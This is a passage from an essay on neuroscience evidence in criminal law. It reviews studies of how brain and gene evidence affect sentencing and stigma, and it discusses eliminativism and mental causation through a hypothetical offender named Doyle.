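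Judges who read about the gene sentenced the man to an average of 12.83 years, about 8% less than the 13.93 years given by the other judges. The proportion of judges who listed mitigating factors rose from 29.7% to 47.8%, according to a summary reprinted in Bownds's *The mis-use of Science* (2012). Time's *My Brain Made Me Do It* reports that the evidence influenced the judges' reasoning more when the defence presented it.

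Both averages were far above the typical sentence for this crime without the diagnosis, which Science News' *Psychopaths get time off for bad brains* puts at nine years. The word "psychopath" may therefore have added four or five years to the man's sentence, while the gene shortened it by about one. The survey can't confirm the increase because no comparison group of judges read about the crime without the diagnosis.

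Guillen Gonzalez and colleagues describe other criticisms of the study. The researchers told the judges that treatment does not work on adult psychopaths, which may have made them think more about danger or retribution. The researchers also gave prosecutors an unrealistic role, since the legal scholar Deborah Denno surveyed American criminal cases involving genetic evidence about behaviour and found none in which the prosecution had introduced it.

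The effect may also depend on what else a court can do with an offender. When Fuss and colleagues repeated the survey with German judges, the genetic evidence made them think the man was less legally responsible, but it did not change the average prison sentence. When the prosecution presented the evidence, 23% of the judges ordered the man into a secure psychiatric hospital, compared with 6% without it. Only about 2% of German judges took part, so those who did may not be typical.

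Guillen Gonzalez and colleagues then tried a similar case on 317 German law students. One group read that a brain injury explained the offender's psychopathy, one read about the MAOA gene, and one read no biological explanation. The injury group judged him less legally responsible than the group with no explanation did. But among students who set a prison term, the injury group gave him about ten years and the group with no explanation about nine, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 33 of the 105 students in the injury group set a prison term, compared with 53 of the 112 in the group with no explanation. That suggests the injury made hospital seem more suitable, although the difference in custody did not pass the researchers' strict test of significance.

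### Testing Greene and Cohen's forecast

Joshua Greene and Jonathan Cohen predicted that brain science would weaken support for retribution, and ten years later Greene helped to test the prediction. In *Free Will and Punishment*, Shariff, Greene and colleagues (2014) first surveyed 244 Americans online. People who believed more strongly in free will supported retribution more, but were no more supportive of punishment that aims at good results.

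Two experiments followed, in which students read about a man who had beaten someone to death. To measure only the desire for retribution, the researchers told the students that the man would first have two years of treatment that was almost certain to stop him reoffending, and that detaining him longer would not deter others. In the first experiment, 46 students read one of two passages by the biologist Francis Crick. Those whose passage rejected free will recommended about five further years in prison on average, while those who read an unrelated passage recommended about ten.

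In the second experiment, some of the 88 students read popular science articles about brain activity that precedes conscious decisions, with no mention of free will. The others read about nuclear power and headache remedies. The students who read about the brain recommended shorter sentences and blamed the killer a little less, rating his blameworthiness at 5.5 out of 7, compared with 6.0 in the other group.

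Shariff and colleagues also asked students about the case at the start and end of a ten-week neuroscience course. Their average sentence fell from 3.41 to 2.91 on a seven-step scale of severity. The average among students on a geography course also fell, from 3.32 to 3.08, and the difference between the two courses could easily have arisen by chance. These results therefore give little reason to think that studying the brain changed anyone's view of punishment.

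In NHPR's *Blame Your Brain*, the psychologist Tania Lombrozo doubts that determinism was responsible for the results. She points out that some neuroscientists think random electrical noise in the brain influences our choices, and that being controlled by noise hardly seems better than being controlled by causes. She suspects that the articles reduced blame simply by describing decisions without mentioning anyone's intentions, beliefs or desires. The comparison between the neural and psychological worlds supports this suspicion, but Shariff and colleagues did not test it.

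The effect on punishment may not be real. Genschow, Cracco and colleagues (2022), in *Manipulating belief in free will and its downstream consequences*, combined nine experiments in which researchers tried to weaken people's belief in free will and then measured how much they wanted to punish. The desire to punish fell by an average of 0.15 standard deviations, a small change that was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The effect tended to appear in the smaller studies but not in the larger ones.

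### Whether doubting free will makes people behave worse

The same meta-analysis bears on a more alarming claim, reported by Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler in 2008, that reading arguments against free will makes people cheat. *Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating?* (Nadelhoffer, Shepard and colleagues, 2020) describes Vohs and Schooler's experiment. Thirty people each read one of two passages by Crick and then did mental arithmetic on a computer, earning money for each correct answer. The experimenters told them that, because of a glitch, the answers would appear on the screen unless they pressed the space bar. People who had read that free will is an illusion let the answers appear more often.

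In a second experiment, with 122 people, some participants marked their own tests and paid themselves a dollar for each correct answer. Those who had read statements supporting determinism took more money than the rest. Vohs and Schooler warned that if deterministic messages make people less ethical, it becomes "imperative" to find ways to insulate the public from the danger.

Nadelhoffer and colleagues largely failed to repeat these results in five studies of 162 to 982 people each, using the same or very similar materials. They often struggled even to change people's beliefs about free will, which must happen before such a change can affect cheating.

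Genschow and colleagues gathered 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. Arguments against free will weakened people's belief in it by about 0.29 standard deviations, but the estimated effects on antisocial behaviour, cheating and punishment were zero after correcting for publication bias. Before the correction, antisocial behaviour, which included being less helpful, rose by 0.33 standard deviations across 23 experiments. Most of this increase came from small studies, and the large ones mostly found no effect. This pattern would be expected if researchers published the small studies that found an effect and left the others unpublished.

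These corrections are rough, especially for cheating, which only eight experiments had measured. Another of the researchers' tests, of the spread of statistically significant results, gave no clear evidence for or against an effect. We can also learn little from the experiments about a society that gave up the idea of free will altogether. Reading a page of Crick makes a small difference to someone's beliefs, and the difference seems to shrink within the hour. Growing up among people who never speak of choice might have a much larger effect, for better or worse.

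People's judgments of an offender may depend more on their beliefs about that offender than on their beliefs about people in general. Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) found that participants' moral judgments did not change when their general belief in free will was changed, but changed strongly with how much choice a particular person seemed to have. Even if Doyle's report implies determinism, that is therefore unlikely to make a judge more lenient, but the judge might become more lenient if the report implies that Doyle, unlike other people, could not choose.

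### Shorter in prison, longer in hospital

Marshall, Lilienfeld and colleagues (2017), in *The role of neurological and psychological explanations in legal judgments*, used a case that resembles Doyle's. After a minor car accident, a man argued with the other driver and strangled him. Across two studies, 1,161 members of the public acted as jurors and read an expert's testimony, based on either brain imaging or psychological testing, that a man like this was a psychopath. In the first study, the expert described both methods as equally accurate.

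The brain evidence did not produce lighter sentences in either of the researchers' two studies, though they had expected it to, as it had in several earlier ones. It did make people think the offender was less dangerous and more likely to benefit from treatment.

In *Reconciling the opposing effects of neurobiological evidence on criminal sentencing judgments*, Allen, Vold and colleagues (2019) suspected that studies of such evidence disagree because they usually ask only for a prison sentence. Someone who thinks an offender is less to blame but needs supervision can't express both opinions in one number. They asked 330 Americans to sentence a man for sexual assault to up to four years in prison, followed by up to four years of compulsory hospital care. Some participants read that neurologists had found a large tumour in the part of the man's brain that controls impulses. Others read that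 psychologists had diagnosed an impulse control disorder, or that he was healthy. The table gives the average years of prison and hospital care, with their total in the last column.

| What participants read about the man | Prison | Hospital | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| He has no disorder | 2.49 | 0.46 | 2.95 |
| Psychological disorder, and therapy worked | 1.39 | 1.27 | 2.66 |
| Psychological disorder, and therapy failed | 1.91 | 2.02 | 3.93 |
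| Tumour, and surgeons removed it | 0.69 | 1.39 | 2.08 |
| Tumour, and surgeons could not remove it | 1.21 | 2.59 | 3.80 |

Participants gave the man a prison term about eight months shorter when he had a tumour than when he had the psychological diagnosis, because they thought he deserved less blame. They also gave him about four more months in hospital on average. The two diagnoses differ in more than vocabulary. A tumour is a growth that invades someone's brain, while an impulse control disorder could be a lifelong habit, so people may reasonably regard them differently.

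Many scholars call brain evidence a double-edged sword, because it may make a defendant seem both less guilty and more dangerous. But in this experiment, the tumour did not make the man seem more dangerous than the psychological disorder did. When treatment had worked, he seemed less dangerous with a tumour (4.3 out of 7) than with the disorder (5.1). When treatment had failed, he scored about 6.2 either way. Participants were reacting mainly to whether anyone could treat him. Allen and colleagues can only guess why the tumour still led to a longer hospital stay. Participants may have felt a duty to care for him, or may have wanted to keep him at a distance.

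Other studies have found that biological evidence does increase fear. Allen and colleagues cite research by Colleen Berryessa in which potential jurors who read about biological risk factors thought the defendant was less responsible but more likely to commit another crime. People's responses to such evidence seem to depend partly on what they think prison is for. Perricone, Baskin-Sommers and Ahn (2022), in *The effect of neuroscientific evidence on sentencing*, gave 784 people different reasons for imprisonment and asked them to sentence a defendant before and after reading brain evidence. The effect of the evidence varied with the reason they were given, and those told to treat retribution as the main goal gave significantly shorter sentences after reading it.

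Doyle's case is closest to the last row of the table because doctors cannot remove his scars. If a court reacted as these participants did, he would spend less time in prison than a healthy man but lose his liberty for about ten months longer overall.

### Less blame and more distance

After the trial, the people who matter most to Doyle will be those who live with him, employ him and treat him. Research on mental illness suggests that a brain explanation may not make them kinder. Blakey and colleagues summarise the usual trade-off, in which people who think a disorder is biological may blame the person less for having it but may also think that he cannot change.

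Loughman and Haslam (2018), in *Neuroscientific explanations and the stigma of mental disorder*, combined 26 studies of brain-based explanations of mental disorder. In the experiments, these explanations made people want more social distance from someone with the disorder, so they were less willing to have that person as a neighbour or colleague, for example. People also thought the person was more dangerous and less likely to recover. Earlier reviews, which included genetic explanations, had found that biological accounts reduced blame, but Loughman and Haslam found no reliable reduction for brain explanations.

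One possible reason is that people treat a brain disorder as part of someone's fixed nature. They can imagine themselves becoming depressed after a divorce, but a man with an abnormal brain seems to them a different kind of person.

Mechanistic descriptions affect clinicians too. In *Effects of biological explanations for mental disorders on clinicians' empathy*, Lebowitz and Ahn (2014) gave American mental health clinicians descriptions of patients that explained their symptoms either biologically or psychosocially. The clinicians reported less empathy when the explanation was biological, even though such an explanation suggests that the patient is not at fault. The descriptions were only a few paragraphs long, and a clinician who met the patient every week might soon forget them, but a clinician assessing Doyle will also start with a few paragraphs.

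These results seem to conflict with Marshall and colleagues' finding that brain evidence made an offender look more treatable. The details of the evidence probably matter, since a tumour or a chemical imbalance may suggest an operation or a pill, while an "abnormal brain" may sound permanent. Blakey and colleagues describe another team's review, which found that people who attribute their own mental illness to biology tend to be more pessimistic about treatment, but become less so when someone explains that biology can change. Their pessimism did not seem to make them less likely to stick with treatment.

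Most of this research is about illnesses such as depression and schizophrenia, and people may see a head injury differently because it can happen to anyone. In an American experiment by Gurley and Marcus, described by Guillen Gonzalez and colleagues, mock jurors were more likely to find a defendant not guilty by reason of insanity if they heard that his disorder began after a brain injury in a car accident. An injury that happened at a known time suggests that the person changed because of it and was not always like this.

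### Brain talk that explains nothing

An expert's references to the brain may also make weak reasoning sound better than it is. In 2008 Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people short accounts of psychological findings, each followed by a good or a bad explanation. Some explanations also included irrelevant neuroscience, introduced by a phrase such as "brain scans indicate". As Marshall and colleagues recount, people could generally tell good explanations from bad ones. But both people with little scientific education and students who had taken a course in cognitive neuroscience found the bad explanations more satisfying when they included irrelevant neuroscience.

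Brain images seem to matter less than words. McCabe and Castel reported in 2008 that a brain image made a scientific article seem more credible, a result since cited hundreds of times. Later studies mostly failed to reproduce it, and brain images did not affect sentencing in Marshall and colleagues' studies. The judge who kept Brian Dugan's brain images from the jury may have excluded the less persuasive part of the evidence.

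*Neuroscience explanations really do satisfy* (Bennett and McLaughlin, 2024) combined 60 experiments and found that irrelevant neuroscience has a small but real effect. The effect was stronger for written text than for images, and it was greater on people's sense that they understood an explanation than on their verdicts in imaginary trials. This agrees with four earlier experiments by Schweitzer and colleagues, which together showed no effect of brain evidence on findings of guilt.

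People also tend to treat a brain scan as proof that something is real. In 2005 Eric Racine, Ofek Bar-Ilan and Judy Illes called this neurorealism, after noticing that journalists cited fMRI to confirm, for example, that people feel pain relief from acupuncture. People can tell whether they are in pain without a scan. Later experiments suggest that the effect of brain scans on readers is weak and depends heavily on context.

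A bigger concern for Doyle is that people may trust a scan more than a better source of evidence. Munro and Munro (2014) asked people whether a political leader with a possible mental impairment should stay in office. Participants thought MRI findings were better evidence than comparable results from cognitive tests. This was especially true of participants who supported the leader's party and so had a motive to believe that something physical was wrong. A reader of Doyle's report may likewise give a picture of his scars more weight than tests of what he can do.

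### Writing the report on Doyle

Nobody has tested a complete set of rules for writing such a report, but the experiments suggest six:

1. Make Doyle the subject of any sentence about what he did. "Doyle hit the driver, and his injury may have made it harder for him to stop" keeps both the man and the injury in view. "Frontal damage caused the assault" invites readers to conclude that Doyle did nothing.
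2. Give the strength of a link whenever you mention the link. Readers may otherwise treat a weak physical cause as a complete excuse. For head injury in general, the expert could use the Swedish conviction figures.
3. Describe what Doyle can still choose to do, and when his control fails. If he can walk away from a quarrel at work but not from one in traffic, a judge can use that information. "Impaired inhibitory control" could describe anything from a short temper to a complete inability to stop.
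4. Discuss blame, danger and treatment separately. A judge can then see which of them is affecting the sentence.
5. Put what can change next to what can't. The scars are permanent, but some people with brain injuries have become less easily angered after training. Say that the change in Doyle began after a fall, so that readers don't assume he was born violent.
6. Remove any detail about the brain that supports no conclusion. If the expert can delete a sentence about the orbitofrontal cortex and the argument is just as good, the sentence was probably only making it sound more scientific. Test results should come before the scan for the same reason.

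A paragraph that followed these rules might read:

> Doyle says he hit the driver because he saw a knife. He had no record of violence before his fall, but has hit people in several arguments since. The scan shows scarring in both frontal lobes, which can make it harder to hold back. Most people with brain injuries are never convicted of violence, so the scarring alone does not show that he could not stop. The scars will not heal, but he may be able to learn to leave an argument earlier.

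Doyle's lawyer might prefer a more mechanical description, hoping for a shorter sentence. The expert should resist, and such a description may not shorten the sentence anyway. Brain evidence did not reduce the prison term in the studies by Marshall and colleagues or in the German students' answers, and it lengthened the hospital stay in the American tumour experiment. The prison will probably also keep a copy of the report after the hearing, and the psychologist who runs the anger training may read it before she has met Doyle.

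## Deciding which words to keep

The advice to keep Doyle as the subject of the sentence depends on his having beliefs and intentions to describe. Most people would accept that he has them, but the philosopher Paul Churchland questions this in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981). He argues that folk psychology is a theory about what goes on inside people, that it is quite probably false, and that a completed neuroscience could replace it.

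### A theory that might be false

Churchland compares talk of beliefs with physics. Physicists rely on laws that hold whatever number fills the blank in "has a mass of *n* kilograms". For example, any object of mass *m* under a net force *f* accelerates at *f*/*m*. The rules people use in everyday life work the same way, except that the blank, as in "hopes that *p*", is filled by a statement instead of a number. Anyone who hopes that *p*, and then discovers that *p*, is pleased. If these rules form a theory, they could be wrong. Looking inward would not settle the matter, because a person who feels sure he has beliefs may be as mistaken as ancient people who felt sure that the sky turned around them every day.

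Churchland then assesses the theory as a scientist would. Beliefs and desires alone cannot explain mental illness, sleep, differences in intelligence, or how someone catches a ball on the run. The theory does especially badly at explaining learning. Babies and animals learn without language, so they presumably do not learn by storing sentence-like beliefs, and folk psychology offers no other account.

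The theory has also narrowed in scope and stagnated. People once explained the wind by its anger and the sea by its fury, but now apply such explanations only to humans and the higher animals. Even there, Churchland thinks we explain one another hardly any better than Sophocles did. Meanwhile, physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience have combined into a single account of the human body, and he sees no sign that beliefs and desires will fit into it. He doesn't claim that anyone has refuted folk psychology yet, but he concludes that it is a serious candidate for elimination.

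He also imagines what might replace it. In one story, neuroscientists describe a person's state as a shape in a space of four or five dimensions and discover the laws governing how such shapes change. Their theory explains learning, mental illness and differences in character, all of which a court would like to understand. Any sentence a person accepts captures only a small part of the underlying shape, so a list of his beliefs leaves out most of his state. People might eventually learn to describe themselves in the new terms and stop mentioning beliefs.

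In a stranger thought experiment, Churchland imagines surgeons linking people's brains directly. The two halves of one brain already exchange signals through a bundle of about 200 million fibres. If each fibre could be in one of two states each second, the bundle would carry 200 million bits a second, whereas spoken English carries fewer than 500. Churchland suggests that hockey teams and ballet companies with such links could coordinate as closely as the halves of a single brain, and that speech might disappear.

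Churchland admits that these stories lack actual substance. They show that people could conceivably live without talk of beliefs, but they offer no replacement that a court could use today for a statement like "he thought it was a knife."

*Does the Man on the Clapham Omnibus have a Labcoat* (Van der Burg and Eardley, 2000) rejects Churchland's premise that folk psychology is an empirical theory, but this may not be enough to defend the existence of beliefs. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, an eliminativist needs only the weaker premise that our concept of belief implies that beliefs have certain features, such as being about things and helping to cause behaviour. If nothing in a person has those features, that person has no beliefs, whether or not the concept belongs to a theory.

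### Prediction and real patterns

The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought folk psychology was far too successful to be false. In his example, a stranger phones from Arizona to invite him to give a lecture, and Fodor says he will be on the three o'clock flight next Tuesday. From those few words, the stranger can predict where Fodor will be several days later, and the prediction will usually be right. Rorty, in *Against Unity*, expects that even if neurologists could one day predict his next remark, predicting it using folk psychology would still be much easier.

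Churchland agrees that people predict one another remarkably well, but replies that a theory can succeed at some tasks and still be badly wrong. That is true, but the failures he lists are weaker evidence against talk of beliefs than they seem. A theory is not false just because it leaves out things it was never used to explain, and nobody ever used talk of beliefs to work out how the eyes judge distance. Mental illness is a more serious gap, since people do try to understand it in terms of beliefs and often fail.

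The charge that folk psychology has stagnated is also doubtful, because researchers have made advances using its own terms. Psychologists discovered hostile attribution bias by studying what people take others to intend, and the Chicago programme that reduced arrests taught boys to check what another boy wanted.

Daniel Dennett, who had earlier argued that a mechanism leaves room for reasons, also defended talk of beliefs by imagining Martians who can predict everything on Earth from physics alone. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares in General Motors, they predict every movement of his fingers on the phone and every vibration of his vocal cords. But the market would have reacted the same way if he had placed the order with different movements, or if someone else had placed it for him. Martians who do not see this have missed a real pattern, which anyone who knows that the broker wants the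 shares can see.

Churchland replies that a defence of this kind can also preserve a terrible theory. Alchemists thought that a spirit called mercury made metals shiny and easy to melt. When chemists found no such spirit, an alchemist could have said that "having the spirit of mercury" only meant being disposed to shine and melt, that many substances share this disposition, and that chemistry therefore could not replace alchemy.

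The comparison with alchemy shows that people can find patterns that do not belong in science. But chemistry replaced alchemy because chemists did the alchemists' own job better. They could distinguish gold from imitations and predict how substances would combine. Neuroscientists cannot yet replace talk of beliefs and intentions in the same way, since they cannot, for example, tell the man in Arizona when to drive to the airport.

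Folk psychology also lets us identify mistakes in thinking, a use that Churchland's comparison with physics does not capture. Some of his opponents say that it describes how a rational person *ought* to think, which no account of neurons could replace. He replies that rules about belief depend on logic just as the gas laws depend on arithmetic, and the gas laws do not prescribe how gases ought to behave. Yet Doyle made a mistake when he took a phone for a knife, which cannot be said of a gas that departs from the law. Churchland expects a mature neuroscience to supply better standards of good thinking, but until it does, a court needs the existing standards to explain what Doyle got wrong.

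### Whether the denial refutes itself

Many critics think an eliminativist contradicts himself, much as Malcolm thought a mechanist would. They argue that if there are no beliefs, the person who says so has no belief to express, and his words are meaningless.

Paul Churchland replies with a parallel from Patricia Churchland. Before modern biology, many people thought that a substance called vital spirit made things alive. One of them could have argued that anyone who denies vital spirit refutes himself, because if he were right he would be dead and unable to speak. The argument fails because it assumes the disputed theory of life. The critics likewise assume that only a belief can give words their meaning.

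This is a good but incomplete reply to the charge of contradiction. Biologists can now explain what makes a speaker alive without appealing to vital spirit, but nobody has explained in comparable detail what makes a sentence meaningful, or an assertion sincere, without mentioning what people believe or intend. *In defence of Churchland-style eliminative materialism* (Tümkaya, 2022) concedes that the theory may be hard to state without the word "belief" for now, but regards this as a limit of our present language and not of logic. A court has to work in that language. If a witness says she saw Doyle throw the first punch, the jury must decide whether she believes it and whether it is true.

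### Demons, weeds and atoms

Someone who wants to eliminate beliefs may be making either of two claims. Irvine and Sprevak (2018), in *Eliminativism about consciousness*, distinguish entity eliminativism, the claim that a thing does not exist, from discourse eliminativism, the claim that scientists should stop talking about it. One can accept either without the other, as these examples show:

| | Scientists should keep the word | Scientists should drop the word |
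|---|---|---|
| **The thing exists** | Neurons | Weeds |
| **The thing does not exist** | Atoms, according to Ernst Mach | Demons |

The physicist Ernst Mach thought that atoms did not exist but that talking about them helped physicists make predictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of weeds. They are real plants, but the word has no place in botany because it groups unrelated species by whether gardeners want them.

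The word "belief" might cover such a mixture of brain states that neuroscientists would do better without it, even if Doyle really did believe that the driver had a knife. That would not be a reason for judges to drop the word. Botanists recognise no such group as weeds, but when a town council orders people to clear the weeds from their gardens, everyone knows roughly what to do. Irvine and Sprevak accordingly limit discourse eliminativism to serious science, and add that scientists rarely give up a way of talking until someone offers a better one. The same should apply to courts, which currently have no other way to distinguish a man who meant to break a jaw from one who slipped.

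### Changing what a word means

People can also keep a word and revise what they mean by it. Physicists learned that light is a form of electromagnetic radiation and corrected many older ideas about it, but they never concluded that light did not exist. According to Tümkaya, the Churchlands themselves have said that "revisionary materialism" would be a more accurate name for their view.

Memory is a good example. In 1953 surgeons removed part of each of Henry Molaison's temporal lobes to treat his epilepsy, and he could no longer form lasting memories of events. The psychologist Brenda Milner asked him to trace a star while watching his hand in a mirror. He improved over several days, although he never remembered having done it before. It is now clearer to say he lost one kind of memory and kept another than to ask whether he could remember.

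"Self-control" may need to be handled in a similar way. A man could lose self-control by failing to notice that he was getting angry, by being unable to stop a movement he had begun, or by not caring enough about the consequences. These failures might have different causes in the brain and need different treatments. An expert who found that Doyle's only problem was stopping movements he had begun could help the court more by saying so than by testifying that he lacked self-control. But if a legislature wrote the narrower term into its insanity defence, some defendants would gain an excuse and others would lose one, and neuroscientists cannot decide whether that would be fair.

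### Intentions that do nothing

Someone can accept that intentions exist and still deny that they have any effect. In *Neuroscience, Justice and the "Mental Causation" Fallacy*, the law professor Humbach (2019) argues that brains cause behaviour and mental states do not. Signals run from the senses through the brain to the muscles, and he sees no point in that sequence where an intention is needed. People think their intentions move them because they notice the intention before the movement. He considers this a fallacy, since one event can follow another without being caused by it.

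Humbach would let people keep talking about intentions. He compares "I did it because I intended to" to "I have holiday pictures on my laptop," which describes the contents of the computer's memory by what appears on its screen. But he thinks the law's reason for punishment fails, because if a guilty state of mind causes nothing, it is harmless, and punishing someone for it makes no sense. On his view, the government could still restrain dangerous people, as a regrettable necessity.

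In *Do Criminal Minds Cause Crime?*, a companion article, Humbach poses a dilemma for defenders of mental causation. If intentions operate independently of neurons, they are spooky forces that nobody would accept in any other field. If they depend on neurons, they are products of a causal chain that began long before the person was born, and so are not truly that person's own. The second half is the familiar argument about determinism, which a compatibilist can answer in the usual ways. The claim that intentions have no effects is a separate challenge.

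Stephen Morse (2008) had already examined the evidence for that challenge, which he calls the No Action Thesis, in *Determinism and the Death of Folk Psychology*. The best-known evidence comes from the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet, who asked people to move a finger whenever they liked. Electrical activity in the brain's motor area began about 550 milliseconds before the movement, and 350 to 400 milliseconds before people were aware of intending to move.

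Morse points out that earlier brain activity may be only an urge rather than a decision, and that the person may still need to form an intention before acting on it. A finger movement that nobody has any reason to make is also a poor model for a crime, which people always have good reason not to commit. These points seem right. Libet's results concern when people become aware of an intention, and an intention could cause an action before the person is aware of it.

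Morse also argues that the thesis gives no guidance, because a person who accepts it cannot just sit and wait for his neurons to fire. He still has to decide what to do. This is true, but the thesis could be correct even if it is useless as advice. Morse also argues that if mental states did nothing, evolution would have used a lot of resources to produce something with no function. Humbach could reply that mental states may be by-products of useful brain states and require no extra resources, just as the sound of a heartbeat is a by-product of the heart pumping blood.

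In *Morse, Mind, and Mental Causation*, Pardo and Patterson (2014) share Morse's confidence in folk psychology but complain that he never explains how a mental state moves a body. They also point out that a desire can cause a movement without being the reason for it. Suppose a waiter wants to spill soup on a rude customer, and the thought alarms him so much that his hands shake and spill the soup. His desire caused the spill, but he did not spill the soup on purpose.

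Pardo and Patterson therefore offer another way to understand explanations by reasons. When a baseball player bunts to move a runner from first base to second, we understand the bunt by seeing what it was for, and they doubt that a court also needs an account of a mental event causing the bat to move. Humbach objects that a purpose can causally explain a movement only if something in the player represented that purpose beforehand. He does not see why that representation should matter morally if it was a brain state, or how it could move a bat if it was a mental state. His objection assumes that it cannot be both. If having that purpose consists in being in a certain brain state, then that state can both move the bat and matter to a judge.

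### Whether a brain can decide

Journalists and scientists often attribute a person's mental states to his brain. Morse describes an experiment in which brain activity predicted whether shoppers would buy a product. He remarks that "there is only a brain in a mall" in a newspaper's account of the experiment, which described the decision as though the shoppers had no part in it.

The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker think it is senseless, not merely false, to say that a brain believes, decides or guesses. In their view, only a whole person or animal can do these things, just as only a whole football team can win a match. Dennett disagrees, and thinks parts of the brain can have mental attributes in a weaker sense.

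Pöyhönen defends a limited use of this language. If a scientist says part of the visual system "guesses" the shape of a half-hidden object, she describes a job that something in the brain must do, and her colleagues can then look for the mechanism that does it. The word is useful as long as nobody mistakes it for a description of the mechanism.

That rule is sensible for a laboratory, but a courtroom needs a stricter one. Hornsby (2000), in *Personal and sub-personal*, defends a distinction from Dennett's early work between explaining what a person does and explaining what happens in her nervous system. She argues that an explanation of the nervous system is no longer about the person. If an expert testified that Doyle's amygdala "believed" there was a knife, the prosecutor could not test that belief by asking the amygdala how clearly it had seen the object. If somebody had measured the response,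 the expert could say instead that Doyle's amygdala responded to the phone much as it responds to weapons, and attribute the belief to Doyle.

### Testing for the difference-maker

Hornsby also gives an everyday example of how thoughts affect what people do. You get on a bus because you think it goes to Westminster, and if you had thought differently, you would have got on a different bus. In *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, List and Menzies (2008) use a precise version of this idea against arguments like Humbach's.

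Their target is the exclusion principle. It holds that if a brain state is enough to produce an act, the mental state that depends on that brain state cannot cause the act as well. List and Menzies reply that a cause has to make a difference. A cause C makes a difference to an effect E if two statements are true:

1. If C were present, E would happen.
2. If C were absent, E would not happen.

Suppose that three patterns of neural activity, N1, N2 and N3, could each realise Doyle's intention to hit the driver, meaning that anyone whose brain is in one of these states has that intention. The patterns differ only in small details, such as whether some neurons fire a thousandth of a second earlier. Doyle's brain was in N1, but N2 or N3 would also have led to a punch.

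N1 passes the first test, because the punch follows. It fails the second, because if Doyle had not been in N1, he would most likely have been in N2 or N3 and hit the driver anyway. His intention passes both tests, because he throws the punch when he has it, and without it his brain would be in none of the three states and he would not throw the punch. So his intention, rather than his exact neural state, made the difference to whether he hit the driver.

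A seizure gives the opposite result. Suppose an abnormal discharge in a man's motor cortex jerks his arm into someone's face. Even if he had been planning to hit that person, his arm would have moved without the plan.

| Event | Proposed cause | With it, does the blow happen? | Without it, does the blow happen? | Does it make the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doyle's punch | The exact state N1 | Yes | Yes, through N2 or N3 | No |
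| Doyle's punch | His intention to hit the driver | Yes | No | Yes |
| A jerk in a seizure | An intention to hit someone | Yes | Yes | No |
| A jerk in a seizure | The discharge in the motor cortex | Yes | No | Yes |

The test favours causes described in the right amount of detail, whether they are mental or physical. The exact pattern of the discharge would fail the test too, because a slightly different discharge would also have moved the arm. If the effect were more specific than a punch, such as the precise trace on an EEG, changing N1 to N2 would change it, and the exact neural state would matter.

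"N1 or N2 or N3" passes the test as well as the intention does, but in practice the list would be enormous, and the only known reason to group these states is that each realises the intention. If neuroscientists found a simple physical feature common to all of them and to no others, a court could refer to that feature instead and reach the same answer.

Humbach rejects this idea of a cause. He points out that on sunny days the hands of his watch move if and only if the sun crosses the sky, yet the watch does not move the sun. He reserves the word "cause" for things that produce an effect by transferring energy or momentum. The watch is a poor parallel, however, because stopping it would not stop the sun, whereas changing Doyle's mind about hitting the driver would have kept his arm down.

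A harder objection to answer is that nobody can change Doyle's intention without also changing his brain, so no experiment could show the intention acting alone. List and Menzies do not need it to act alone, since on their account the intention works through whichever neural state realises it. Someone who insists that a cause must transfer energy will still say that only N1 was a cause. But courts do not generally use "cause" that way. They can hold that a lifeguard caused a death by ignoring a drowning child, although he transferred no energy to anyone.

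The argument also depends on facts that nobody has established. Neuroscientists cannot list the brain states that realise an intention, or prove that the person would still throw the punch if one of those states were slightly different. The person probably would, because brains are noisy and people still manage to do what they intend, but List and Menzies themselves accept that the exclusion principle may hold in some cases and fail in others.

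### A rule for choosing

The test suggests a practical rule, which is to use the words that name what would have had to be different for the outcome to be different, and to add no more detail than the outcome depends on. A court or clinic could apply it in four steps:

1. State the outcome and what you are comparing it with. "Why did he punch the man instead of shouting?" and "Why does he hit people now, when he never used to?" are separate questions.
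2. For each proposed cause, ask whether the outcome would have followed with it and failed to follow without it.
3. Keep the description that passes. If a mental and a neural description both pass, keep both and say what each one explains.
4. Decide separately whether the person has an excuse.

Addiction is a good test case because people argue about it as though only one vocabulary could be right. In 1997 Alan Leshner, then director of the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, argued that addiction is a brain disease because long-term drug use changes the brain in ways that persist after a person stops. The psychologist Gene Heyman later called it a disorder of choice, since many addicted people stop when the drawbacks and rewards change. The sociologist Lee Robins found that only about one in eight American soldiers who became addicted to narcotics in Vietnam were addicted again, even briefly,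 within three years of coming home. Those men had left a war and a plentiful supply of heroin, so the finding shows that circumstances matter a great deal, but not that anyone can stop at will.

A woman addicted to heroin might cross the city because her dealer has moved. If she thought he was still at his old address, she would go there instead, so where she goes depends on what she believes. Morse is right that someone who seeks out a drug is acting intentionally. If her hands shake from withdrawal on the way, no belief or intention explains the shaking, and a neural description is the right one.

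We need both vocabularies to explain her craving. It is a desire for heroin, so it belongs to folk psychology, but arguing with her may barely weaken it, while methadone, which acts on the same receptors as heroin, may weaken it much more. A doctor has to mention the brain to explain why the craving is so strong and how to treat it. "Disease" and "choice" are therefore compatible answers to different questions. Neither settles whether a court should excuse her for stealing to pay the dealer. Morse allows that the law might treat her as compelled if the craving was hard enough to resist.

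The Virginia schoolteacher's tumour clearly passes the test as a cause of his behaviour, because the behaviour stopped both times surgeons removed it. His belief that other people would object also passes, but only as an explanation of why he kept his collection secret. A report that mentioned only his desires and beliefs would have described each act correctly, but it would have led to therapy instead of surgery.

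Doyle's case is the most difficult of these because his belief and his intention may give different results. His intention to hit the driver passes. His injury probably passes when the question is why he has become violent since his fall. It is unclear whether his belief that he saw a knife passes. If he would have lowered his fist on hearing that the object was a phone, the belief made the difference. If he was so angry about the parking space that he would have swung anyway, the belief does not explain why he swung, even if it was sincere.

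Nobody can rerun the quarrel, but other evidence bears on whether Doyle would have thrown the punch without the knife. He hit his brother-in-law over a loan, with no weapon in sight, which suggests that he does not need to see a threat before he hits someone. A witness might remember whether he had raised his fist before the driver's hand moved. Until someone finds out, the expert should leave the question open and write that Doyle meant to hit the driver and that the injury probably helps to explain why he now hits people.
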